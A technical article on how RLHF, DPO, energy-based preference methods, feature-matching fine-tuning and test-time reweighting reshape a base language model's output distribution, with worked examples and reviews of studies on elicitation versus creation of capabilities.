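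At more moderate settings, the remaining probability can matter. At β = 0.25, the probability of the insulting reply to the poem falls from 9 per cent to 0.012 per cent, but a service that handled a million such conversations a day would still produce about 118 insults daily. Removing them entirely requires a hard filter. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution sets the probability of any text with a curse to 0 and rescales the reference probabilities of the rest. In energy terms, the forbidden texts have infinite energy, while the others keep their relative probabilities. Dai and Du show that a pass-or-fail reward approaches such a filter as β goes to zero, with the limit being the reference model's distribution over the responses that pass.

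Subtracting the reward term from the new energy would restore the pretrained model's probabilities exactly. But further training acts on the weights rather than on the reward term directly, so the formula doesn't predict how easily further training would undo alignment.

### The price of a rare behavior

The word "prior" suggests a constraint, and its strength depends on how much KL divergence a given change requires. Suppose a behavior, such as frank criticism in any wording, has probability *p* in the reference model, and training is to raise it to *a*. The smallest possible divergence from the reference model is

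KL = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses this two-outcome formula to study how far users can shift an aligned model's recommendations. Grouping responses into broad behaviors cannot increase the KL divergence, so the value computed from two groups is never more than the value computed over full text. The two are equal when training doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group, as is true of p\* if the reward depends only on whether the behavior occurs.

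The table shows what it takes to raise a behavior's probability to 90 per cent. The last two columns give the reward advantage needed at β = 0.1 and the share of raters who, under the Bradley–Terry model, would have to prefer the behavior.

| Probability in the reference model | KL cost | Reward advantage | Raters in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 nats | 0.22 | 55% |
| 1% | 3.8 nats | 0.68 | 66% |
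| 0.1% | 5.9 nats | 0.91 | 71% |
| One in a million | 12.1 nats | 1.60 | 83% |
| One in a billion | 18.3 nats | 2.29 | 91% |

Each further factor of ten in rarity adds only about 2.1 nats to the KL divergence needed to make a behavior dominant, and a behavior that is 10,000 times rarer than another needs about three times as much. Measured this way, the prior is a weak constraint. If five out of six raters preferred a one-in-a-million behavior, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would show it nine times out of ten.

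The same logic applies to suppressing a behavior. Park calculates that reducing a recommendation to even odds takes 0.51 nats if the model initially makes it 90 per cent of the time, 1.61 nats from 99 per cent and 2.76 nats from 99.9 per cent. Park concludes that a strong initial preference is "effectively irreversible when deviation budgets are small". This conclusion depends mostly on the budget being small, because even 2.76 nats is less than it takes to make a one-per-cent behavior dominant. Park's budget also represents what prompts and workflows can do to a finished model, which may be much less than further training can do.

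One simple way to improve responses is to draw *N* of them from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. Dai and Du give the resulting divergence as at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. By this measure, 3.8 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 120 responses, and 12.1 nats to choosing the best of about 490,000. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *N*, a change that is small in nats can require a very large number of samples.

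Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model writes during training. In 100,000 attempts, a one-in-a-million behavior has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing. The optimum p\* would still favor it, because the formula assumes that the reward acts on every possible response. For very rare behaviors, the practical limit is therefore more likely to be which responses the model samples than the KL penalty.

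### Supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and reward

The examples so far have used the pretrained model as the reference, but the reference is usually a later model. Lambert describes it as the model from the previous training stage, which in the standard RLHF sequence is the SFT model. The final energy then has three parts: the base model's energy, a correction from SFT and the reward term. Pretraining therefore enters indirectly, through the SFT model, and reinforcement learning preserves the SFT model's probability ratios between equally rewarded responses.

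If preference training in the *Value Drifts* experiments gave different stances nearly equal rewards, this arrangement would explain why it barely changed the stances the model had after SFT. A clear and consistent reward for one stance could have outweighed the prior with only a modest KL penalty, so the experiments don't show that the prior was too strong to overcome.

Li and Liu propose treating SFT as an energy as well. Since SFT has no reward, they ask which energy would turn the base model into the distribution of the example responses, p_demo, and solve for it:

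E_SFT(y) = −β ln(p_demo(y)/p₀(y)).

In this example, p₀ is the base model. Suppose the demonstrations for the weak poem contain 90 per cent frank criticism, 9 per cent flattery and 1 per cent insults. With β = 1, the SFT energies are −1.3 for frank criticism, 2.0 for flattery and 2.2 for insults. Adding them to the base model's energies reproduces the proportions in the demonstrations exactly. The choice of β doesn't change this result, because the SFT energies are proportional to β and the formula for p\* divides by it.

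This energy alone explains nothing, because it is derived from the result it is supposed to explain. Demonstrations that were 90 per cent insults would yield an equally valid energy. Li and Liu caution that real SFT doesn't construct such an energy and only raises the probability of the examples. Their formula is mainly useful for measuring how far the demonstrations depart from the base model. A demonstrated response that the base model almost never produces gets a very large negative energy. According to Li and Liu, reweighting stops being a meaningful description once the base probability reaches zero.

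A reward can be just as circular. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a case in which the reward is positive for responses that the reference model makes less likely than a chosen target distribution does, and negative for those it makes more likely. That target is then the exact optimum of KL-penalized training. With a suitable reward, any distribution over the reference model's possible responses can be the optimum, so the equation alone places almost no limit on where post-training can end up. The prior limits the outcome only when something independent of the target, such as human ratings, fixes the size of the rewards.

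The SFT energy is also undefined for prompts that the demonstrations don't cover, since there is no example distribution from which to calculate it. A model trained on frank replies to poems may or may not become franker about business plans, depending on how the network generalizes across prompts. The energy formula can't predict this because it applies to each prompt separately.

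## Preference optimization as the fitting of an energy

The formula for the optimum turns a reward into a distribution over responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, inverts this formula to recover a reward from the language model's probabilities, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning. DPO became a standard method, and many later papers either correct its flaws or fit an energy in another way.

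### The reward implied by a language model

Solving p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z.

The first term needs only two probabilities, which language models compute quickly. The second contains the partition function, which nobody can compute. However, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β ln Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels:

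P(1 over 2) = σ(β ln(p\*(1)/p₀(1)) − β ln(p\*(2)/p₀(2))), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

DPO puts the model in training, *p*, in place of p\*. The quantity r̂(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) is the implicit reward of a response. For each pair in the dataset, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)).

Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

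In the earlier example with the weak poem, the rewards were 1 for frank criticism, 0 for flattery and −1 for an insult. With β = 0.5, the optimal model gave these replies 72.7, 26.8 and 0.5 per cent of the probability. Its implicit rewards are 0.54, −0.46 and −1.46, each lower than the true reward by β ln Z = 0.46. In general, a model is the optimum of KL-penalized training exactly when its implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

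The reference model stays frozen during DPO and serves as the baseline for every implicit reward. If DPO reaches the optimum, it preserves the reference model's probability ratios between equally rewarded responses, as reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning is limited to responses the model writes during training, but DPO's dataset can include responses from people or other models, so DPO can raise the probability of a response that the model would almost never have sampled.

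### Responses that nobody compared

The derivation assumes that fitting the comparisons recovers the true rewards. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it may not, because the DPO loss can have many minimizers, only one of which is the optimum.

Suppose raters compare frank criticism with flattery but never see an insult, and 73 per cent of them prefer frank criticism, in line with the true rewards. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of frank criticism to flattery, and it is lowest when the model gives frank criticism 2.72 times as often as flattery. The model can keep that ratio whatever share of its responses are insults.

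| Insults | Frank criticism | Flattery | DPO loss | Implicit reward of an insult minus that of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.582 | −1.0 |
| 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 0.582 | 0.5 |
| 90.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 0.582 | 2.8 |

All three models fit the comparisons perfectly, but only the one with 0.5 per cent insults is the optimum for the true rewards.

The general proof by Hong and colleagues works in the same way. It starts with any model that minimizes the loss, shrinks the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor, and gives the freed probability to a response that nobody compared. The differences between the implicit rewards of the compared responses stay the same, and so does the loss. More raters would not help, because even unlimited comparisons of frank criticism with flattery carry no information about insults. A similar problem arises when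 the comparisons fall into separate groups. If raters compare frank replies only with each other and flattering replies only with each other, the data do not determine the balance between frankness and flattery.

A typical real dataset compares only two to four of the practically unlimited number of possible responses to a prompt, so the minimizer that training finds depends on where it starts and on how the network generalizes. If the model had one adjustable score for each of the three replies, every update would raise the score of frank criticism, lower that of flattery by the same amount and leave that of the insult unchanged. Starting from the reference model, training would end with insults still at 9.0 per cent. In this simplified case, DPO preserves the unwanted behavior because no comparison included it, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty.

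In an actual network, training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Hong and colleagues tested whether these changes go in the right direction by computing a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards for mismatched responses, meaning answers to some other prompt. Hardly anyone would prefer such an answer, so its implicit reward should be far below that of an ordinary rejected answer, but it was not substantially lower.

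There is some disagreement about how closely rewards need to match. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several drafts, but it does not fix the optimum of KL-penalized training, which also depends on the size of the reward differences. Doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. In the example, even the ranking can be wrong, since the model that leaves insults at 9.0 per cent gives them a higher implicit reward than flattery.

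Other objections to Bradley–Terry concern its use of a single score for each response. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce such a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that any Bradley–Terry reward model does no better than a random guess on these preferences. Replacing Bradley–Terry with an energy for each response wouldn't help, because an energy is also a single number.

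*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives each response a distribution over scores instead of a single score, p(r) ∝ exp(f(r)), where a neural network computes *f* from the response and a candidate score. Such a distribution can distinguish a reply that everyone finds fairly good from one that half the raters love and half dislike. Bradley–Terry and the older Thurstone model each assume a different bell-shaped noise in people's judgments, while this model can learn the shape. Its energy is defined over the possible scores of one response, so it differs from the energy that ranks responses. It does not depend on the reference model, and the language model's behavior stays the same until someone uses the scores for training or selection.

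### An energy over every possible response

Hong and colleagues remove the ambiguity by changing the question that the preference model answers. Bradley–Terry gives the probability that one response beats another. Their energy-based model gives the probability that people would rate a response above every other possible response:

P(y is best) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)).

This is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −r(y). It describes people's judgments, not the language model's outputs. To fit it, we replace the true reward with the implicit reward r̂ and look for the language model that makes the observed best responses most likely.

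The best fit is unique. The average log-likelihood is highest only when the fitted distribution equals the true one. Taking logarithms of both gives the condition for the optimum, r̂(y) = r(y) + C for every response y. The constant *C* is fixed because the language model's probabilities, p₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β), must add up to one.

In the poem example, the true rewards imply that people would choose the insult as the best of the three replies 9 per cent of the time. The implicit rewards of the model that gives 0.5 per cent insults predict exactly this rate. Those of the models that give 9.0 and 90 per cent insults predict 31 and 81 per cent, respectively. Data on best replies can therefore distinguish the three models, even though they have the same DPO loss.

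The theorem is strong partly because it assumes data that nobody can measure, namely how often people would rate each possible response best. The Bradley–Terry fit would also be unique if the set of responses were finite, raters disagreed somewhat, and comparisons connected every response to every other, directly or through a chain. Hong and colleagues also assume that people would ever rate only finitely many responses best, and that all others have a reward of minus infinity. The optimum then gives those other responses zero probability, and among the rest it preserves the reference model's probability ratios between equally rewarded responses, as before.

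Since the sum over all responses is out of reach, the practical method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), uses a small sample. It compares the winner with the rejected response and with a few mismatched responses from other prompts in the same training batch:

loss = −ln[exp(r̂(winner)) / (exp(r̂(winner)) + exp(r̂(loser)) + Σ exp(r̂(mismatched)))].

Without the mismatched responses, the EPA loss is the DPO loss. Suppose the winner has an implicit reward of 0.5, the loser has −0.5, and two mismatched responses each have 0. The EPA loss is then 0.95. If training lowers the rewards of both mismatched responses to −2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the EPA loss falls to 0.43. The DPO loss is 0.31 in both cases.

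Mismatched responses fill only part of the gap that DPO leaves. They train the model to lower the probability of irrelevant text, but an insulting reply about the poem is relevant and would rarely appear as an answer to another prompt. Unless the dataset includes insults among the rejected responses, EPA, like DPO, must rely on the network's generalization to make them less likely.

In a 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT and served as both reference and starting point. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answers to its own, here corrected for length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. The margin in the last two rows is a constant added to the loser's implicit reward, which forces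 the model to separate winner and loser further.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.2% | 6.44 |
| DPO | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| EPA, 2 mismatched responses | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| EPA, 6 mismatched responses | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| Mismatched responses only | 9.4% | 6.57 |
| DPO with a margin | 22.3% | 7.67 |
| EPA with a margin | 23.0% | 7.68 |

EPA beat DPO on both benchmarks and was less prone to overfitting. DPO's performance began to deteriorate rapidly after one pass through the data, while EPA's peaked after two. When each prompt came with three rejected responses, adding two mismatched ones raised the AlpacaEval score from 17.3 to 22.0 per cent. The two methods were indistinguishable, however, at low KL divergence from the reference model.

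These results are weaker evidence for the theory than for the method. Under the theory, more negatives should give a better approximation, but training with six mismatched responses scored worse on AlpacaEval than training with none. Adding a margin, which is unrelated to uniqueness, improved DPO more than switching to EPA did, and left EPA only 0.7 points ahead. EPA may therefore help largely because it makes the contrast harder. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that EPA may not be the best way to approximate their model and needs more memory and computation than DPO.

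They set β to 0.01 in the main comparison. At that value, if 73 per cent of raters prefer the winner, the optimum shifts the log-odds of the pair by 100 nats from those of the reference model. A target this far away hardly constrains the model, so stopping after at most three passes through the data probably did more than β to keep it near the reference.

### Matching the features of whole responses

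Preference data rank individual responses, but developers may also want to control how often something happens across many responses. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman proposed a method for this in 2021. For example, a developer might want half of all generated biographies to be about women when the reference model produces only 10 per cent. Many distributions satisfy this requirement, and the method picks the one closest to the reference model in KL divergence. Here, that distribution multiplies the odds of a biography being about a woman by nine, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.51 nats. Within each gender, all relative probabilities, such as those of scientists and singers, stay as they were in the reference model. Hong and colleagues describe this line of work as fixing the energy in advance and then training the language model to match the distribution it defines.

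Energy-based fine-tuning extends the idea from one chosen statistic to thousands that a network computes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, start from a weakness of SFT. During SFT, the model predicts each token after a correct example text, but in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. Their method trains on what the model itself writes. It has four steps:

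1. The model writes four short continuations of a text, each eight tokens long.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the continuations and the example continuation. Its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth serve as the features, φ.
3. Each continuation earns a reward for resembling the example's features and loses some for resembling the model's other continuations.
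4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of continuations with high rewards.

The penalty for resemblance in the third step keeps the model from writing one good continuation every time. Together, the two parts of the reward reduce the squared distance between the average features of generated text and those of example text:

loss = ‖average φ(generated) − average φ(example)‖².

Jelassi and colleagues show that if one adds a KL penalty to this loss, the optimum is again a reweighted reference model:

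p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(−χ · φ(y)).

Here χ is a list of prompt-dependent weights, one for each feature. The added energy is a weighted sum of the features, and it appears where RLHF has a reward divided by β.

Two responses with the same features therefore keep their old probability ratio, so crude features can make unwanted responses more likely. Suppose the only feature is whether a reply points out a fault in the poem, and 90 per cent of the example replies do so, all of them kindly. Frank criticism and insults both have this feature. A reweighting that matched the average exactly would cut flattery to 10 per cent and raise frank criticism to 66 per cent, but it would also raise insults from 9 to 24 per cent, although the examples contain none.

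Without the KL penalty, the crude feature would leave the balance between frank criticism and insults undetermined, much as DPO leaves the share of replies that nobody compared. With sufficiently rich features, matching the averages means matching the entire distribution of examples, so the trained model need not preserve any ratio from the reference model. Jelassi and colleagues suspect that their features come close to this, and they left the KL penalty out of their experiments. The reweighting formula is thus an interpretation of their method, not a description of the training they ran, in which the base model provided the starting weights and the features but was not a fixed prior.

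They compared the method with SFT and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward is whether a program passes all its tests. For programming questions, all the methods in the table started from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The loss is the next-token loss on held-out example answers. "Single answer" is the accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token, and "any of 16" is the share of problems that at least one of sixteen samples solves.

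| Model | Loss on examples | Feature distance | Single answer | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Jelassi and colleagues matched the accuracy of RLVR with energy-based fine-tuning, without running any tests during training. The method's advantage over RLVR is small and depends on the measure. With one random sample per problem, RLVR after a first round of SFT did better, solving 52.9 per cent of problems compared with 51.0 per cent for energy-based fine-tuning from the base model. The advantage over SFT is larger and extended to programming languages absent from the training data, where SFT reduced accuracy from 50.6 to 46.5 per cent and energy-based fine-tuning raised it to 52.4 per cent.

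The loss on examples is more informative about how the methods change a model. RLVR more than doubled this loss, so the model passed more tests but gave much less probability to the example answers. Energy-based fine-tuning improved both the pass rate and the loss, and reached a lower loss than SFT, which trains on that loss directly. Part of the improvement came from mixing next-token loss into the objective, but feature matching alone reduced the loss to about 0.25. Therefore, two models with nearly the same test accuracy can have very different output distributions.

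With Llama 3.2 1B, energy-based fine-tuning scored 0.725 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.717 for SFT and 0.697 for RLVR. The main experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains on programming persisted up to 7 billion. All of the tasks had example answers to imitate, so the results do not show whether matching features would instill honesty or remove flattery. They also do not show that the method depends on concepts from pretraining, because performance fell only modestly when the researchers replaced the feature network's weights with random numbers.

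### Reweighting a model without training it

If the optimal distribution is known, one can try to sample from it directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, do this with a procedure called energy-guided test-time scaling, which leaves every weight of the reference model untouched. It relies on an exact formula for the next piece of a response:

p\*(next piece) ∝ p₀(next piece) × average of exp(r/β) over completions.

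The average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the response after that piece. Its logarithm serves as the forward-looking value *V* in the conversion from whole responses to tokens. A trained model has to encode this value in its weights, whereas ETS estimates it by sampling. The reference model proposes several next pieces and writes a few completions of each. ETS then picks one piece with probability proportional to its estimated average, and repeats until the response is finished.

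Suppose the reference model opens its reply to the poem with praise 75 per cent of the time and with a remark about the rhythm the other 25 per cent. Of the replies that open with praise, 90 per cent turn out to be flattery and 10 per cent frank criticism. Of those that open with the remark, 80 per cent turn out to be frank criticism and 20 per cent insults. With the earlier rewards and β = 0.5, exp(r/β) averages 1.6 after praise and 5.9 after the remark. Multiplying the original probability of each opening by its average and rescaling raises the share of replies that open with the remark from 25 to 55 per cent.

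With unlimited candidates and completions, ETS would sample from p\* exactly. Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of candidates, and at the same rate with the number of completions. Their bound also grows with the number of times ETS intervenes in a response. With a single intervention and β close to zero, ETS reduces to drawing several responses and keeping the best.

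Li and colleagues tested ETS with a reward based on majority vote instead of human preferences. A completion earned 1 if its final answer agreed with the majority of completions and 0 otherwise. ETS raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming from 60.6 to 69.3 per cent. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 66.0 per cent by changing the weights. ETS took 7.4 times as long per answer as ordinary sampling, while the GRPO model needed no extra time. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 44.0 per cent before, 54.8 with ETS and 48.1 with GRPO. Both models had already gone through post-training, so the reference was an assistant and not a base model. Even equal accuracy would not establish that ETS and GRPO produce the same distribution of answers.

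In theory, perfect KL-penalized training and perfect ETS would give every response the same probability if they used the same reference model, reward and β. This is a stronger conclusion than the benchmarks support, and it means that no test that only samples responses could distinguish the two. But ETS leaves the original weights unchanged, and turning it off immediately restores the old behavior. Even a large change in outputs can therefore occur without any change to the network, and this would also be true if the reference were a base model and the reward favored honesty.

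The converse does not follow, because training that reaches the same distribution changes the weights. Like reinforcement learning, ETS is also limited in practice because the reward applies only to responses that the model generates.

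## When a change is only a shift of probability

Reweighting can turn any language model into any other, provided both give every text at least a tiny probability, as ordinary models do. The implicit reward in DPO is the reward that produces this reweighting. The claim that post-training only reweights a base model would therefore be true whatever ordinary model post-training produced.

A finished assistant is a reweighting even of an untrained network that gives all tokens about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that network gives any particular twenty-token reply a nonzero probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. By that standard, everything the model learned in pretraining, including French and long multiplication, was only a shift of probability, so the description isn't specific to post-training.

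The claim needs a limit on the size of the change, or on the effort needed to elicit the behavior from the base model. For example, making the untrained network reliably give one chosen twenty-token reply requires a KL divergence of 230 nats, compared with about 12 for making a one-in-a-million behavior dominant.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu define the limit in terms of effort. They call the behaviors that a model can produce within a finite budget its accessible support, and they sort behaviors into four regions by how the base model could reach them.

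| Region | What the base model does | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces the behavior reliably in ordinary sampling | Stabilize it, which SFT and reinforcement learning may do about equally well |
| Tail | Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear among many samples | Select the rare successes and make them common |
| Behind a barrier | Would have to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Change how the model generates responses, for instance with search, tools or rewards for good steps |
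| Unsupported | Never produces it | Bring in new information, such as more pretraining data |

A basin here is a region of outputs, not of weights. Li and Liu count changes within basins and tails as elicitation. Their main example of creation is getting past a barrier.

The probability of the final response does not distinguish tails from barriers. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete proof then has a probability of one in ten billion, so ordinary sampling would need about ten billion attempts to produce one. If a checker can confirm each step, however, a search can keep the correct steps and retry only the current one, which takes about 100 single-step attempts in total.

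The unsupported region is a limiting case. Li and Liu define it by a base probability of zero, but in practice it contains behaviors too improbable to matter. They call accessible support a diagnostic concept and offer no unique way to estimate it. Its boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the test of success and the amount of computation. The same training run can therefore count as creation under a budget of 100 samples and as elicitation under a budget of 10,000. This is still an improvement on the unbounded claim, because whether training created or elicited a behavior has an answer once someone states the budget.

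### The cost of finding a rare behavior

A limit in nats and a limit in samples can lead to very different conclusions about which changes are feasible. A response with a probability of one in a million takes a million samples on average to appear once, and about three million for a 95 per cent chance of appearing. A response with a probability of one in a billion takes a thousand times as many samples, but the KL divergence needed to make it dominant is only about 6 nats higher. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, and training runs often draw only eight responses per problem, so even a response with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only about 8 per cent of these batches.

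When a person or a stronger model demonstrates a response, the model being trained doesn't have to find it. Li and Liu therefore object to many comparisons in which reinforcement learning beats SFT. If reinforcement learning used a checker to pick out rare successes while SFT had only ordinary examples, the fair comparison is with SFT on samples chosen by the same checker.

Failure to find a behavior doesn't prove its absence either. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* that if a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700, with 95 per cent confidence. The rate could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in a trillion, and finding a correct answer would take far more attempts at the second rate than at the first.

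### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

The superficial alignment hypothesis is an earlier form of the claim that post-training only reweights. Zhou and colleagues based it on LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), where SFT on about 1,000 examples was enough to produce a capable assistant. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later work that supports the hypothesis by finding that SFT mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens and preserves the model's representations of meaning.

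The small number of examples shows that the change is easy to bring about, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that the capability was already in the base model, because a few examples can have large effects if the network generalizes widely from them. Some critics also pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, which they took to mean that the capability was not simply already present. Neither these critics nor supporters of the elicitation view had said how much training would be too much to count as elicitation.

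*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how long a program has to be to get a given level of performance out of a model. It compares untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of two small open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. Strong performance could already be reached from the pretrained versions, but post-training makes the programs needed to reach it far shorter. On this measure, superficiality is a matter of degree.

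*Represented but misread* (2026) gives the hypothesis less support. It separates a model's representation of a text from its use of that representation in an answer. Post-training left the representation largely intact, as the hypothesis predicts. But in some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, it left less of the relevant information available at the position where the model gives its answer. The change involved weights in early layers, not just the final formatting of the output, and it affected the quality of the model's judgments. So post-training can change more than style, because a model can keep what it learned in pretraining and still become worse at using it.

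### Random numbers before and after alignment

Formats and judgments are hard to compare across training stages because there are too many possible outputs to list. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) chose tasks with few valid answers so that they could measure the whole distribution. They gave models fifteen random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die, picking a digit from 0 to 9 or naming a prime number below 200.

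Each task had 100 prefixes, the opening words of a reply that the model then had to complete. Some were playful ("drum roll... your lucky number is:") and others formal ("According to my calculations, the number is"). Collecting 2,000 valid answers for each prefix gave 100 distributions per task for each version of a model. The models were OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released checkpoints from before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

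The base models' answers depended heavily on the prefix. When asked for a digit, a model might strongly favor 7 after one prefix and 1 after another. After SFT, the 100 distributions for a task were nearly identical and closely matched one that the base model had already produced. Samanta and colleagues compare this to crystallization, in which a disordered liquid takes on the structure of a seed crystal.

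To measure the collapse, the researchers used as the seed the base-model distribution with the smallest average distance from the SFT distributions. They divided the seed's largest distance from any SFT distribution by its largest distance from any base distribution. This ratio dropped sharply at SFT. During DPO and reinforcement learning, the distributions moved slightly away from the seed's shape, but probability concentrated further on the seed's peaks. The researchers took the most likely answers that together made up 90 per cent of the seed and tracked how much probability each later model gave them. This probability reached about 1.43 times the base model's level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. For example, if a base model gave these answers 60 per cent of its probability on average, 1.43 times that would be 86 per cent.

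The seed also carried over between models. A distribution from one family's base model could match the other family's collapsed distribution, although the two had separate training pipelines. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the choice of seed depends more on the task and on language data than on a particular model. Similar fine-tuning examples in the two pipelines could also explain the match.

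One of the fifteen tasks, picking a number from 1 to 500, did not fit the pattern. The models' distributions still moved close to the seed at SFT and stayed there, but the share of probability on the seed's peaks fell. Samanta and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly when answers are spread over so many options. In two open-ended tasks, naming a random color and giving a one-word metaphor about time, none of the 100 prefixes recovered a seed in the base model. The researchers used the average SFT distribution instead and found that DPO and reinforcement learning concentrated probability on that distribution's peaks. This supports the account of the later stages but leaves open whether SFT selected something the base model already had.

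The procedure for finding a seed is also lenient, because it picks the best match out of 100 candidates after the SFT result is known. The comparison between families works the same way. A stricter test would specify the seed before SFT, which Samanta and colleagues list as future work. In their ethics statement, they conclude that alignment "cannot fully escape" distributions in the base model, which is a stronger claim than these data support. The base model readily produces every digit, so training on 900 examples of the digit 3 would presumably have made 3 the usual answer.

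The experiment shows that a shift of probability can reach well beyond one prompt. The base model favored 7 only after certain openings, whereas the fine-tuned model gave much the same distribution after all 100. The energy formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't explain why the distribution should be so similar across prompts.

### Attempts at problems the base model cannot solve

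The dispute over what post-training can add is sharpest for reasoning, because a checker can decide whether an answer is right. It concerns reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k. The model answers each problem *k* times, and a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is right. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its expected score on that problem is

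pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A success rate of 1 per cent gives a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Pass@*k* measures reliability when *k* is small and approximates the set of problems that the model can solve at all when *k* is large. The small-*k* and large-*k* scores can move in opposite directions, as in this example with two problems.

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
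|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, and did not give them new ways of reasoning.

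With many attempts, a model can also guess correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the RLVR model had one for 23 of its 25. The researchers also checked whether the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR model's solutions. It did, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*, as one would expect if demonstrations mean the model no longer has to find solutions itself.

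Part of the result is hard to reconcile with reweighting, even though people often cite it in support of that view. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall for any *k*. If training followed the formula exactly, the base model would have no advantage on any problem at 256 attempts. The losses must therefore come from the small number of samples, from shared weights that carry changes over to problems outside the training set, or from runs that leave out the KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

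### Gains and losses after long training

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that their models had not trained for long enough. NVIDIA's ProRL ran reinforcement learning for many more steps and periodically replaced the reference model with a newer one. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL researchers reported lasting gains in what the model could solve on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others.

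Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, compared it question by question with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it started from. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388. The second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. When success rates are very low, chance can determine which model solves a question, but it would not normally produce more than three losses for every gain.

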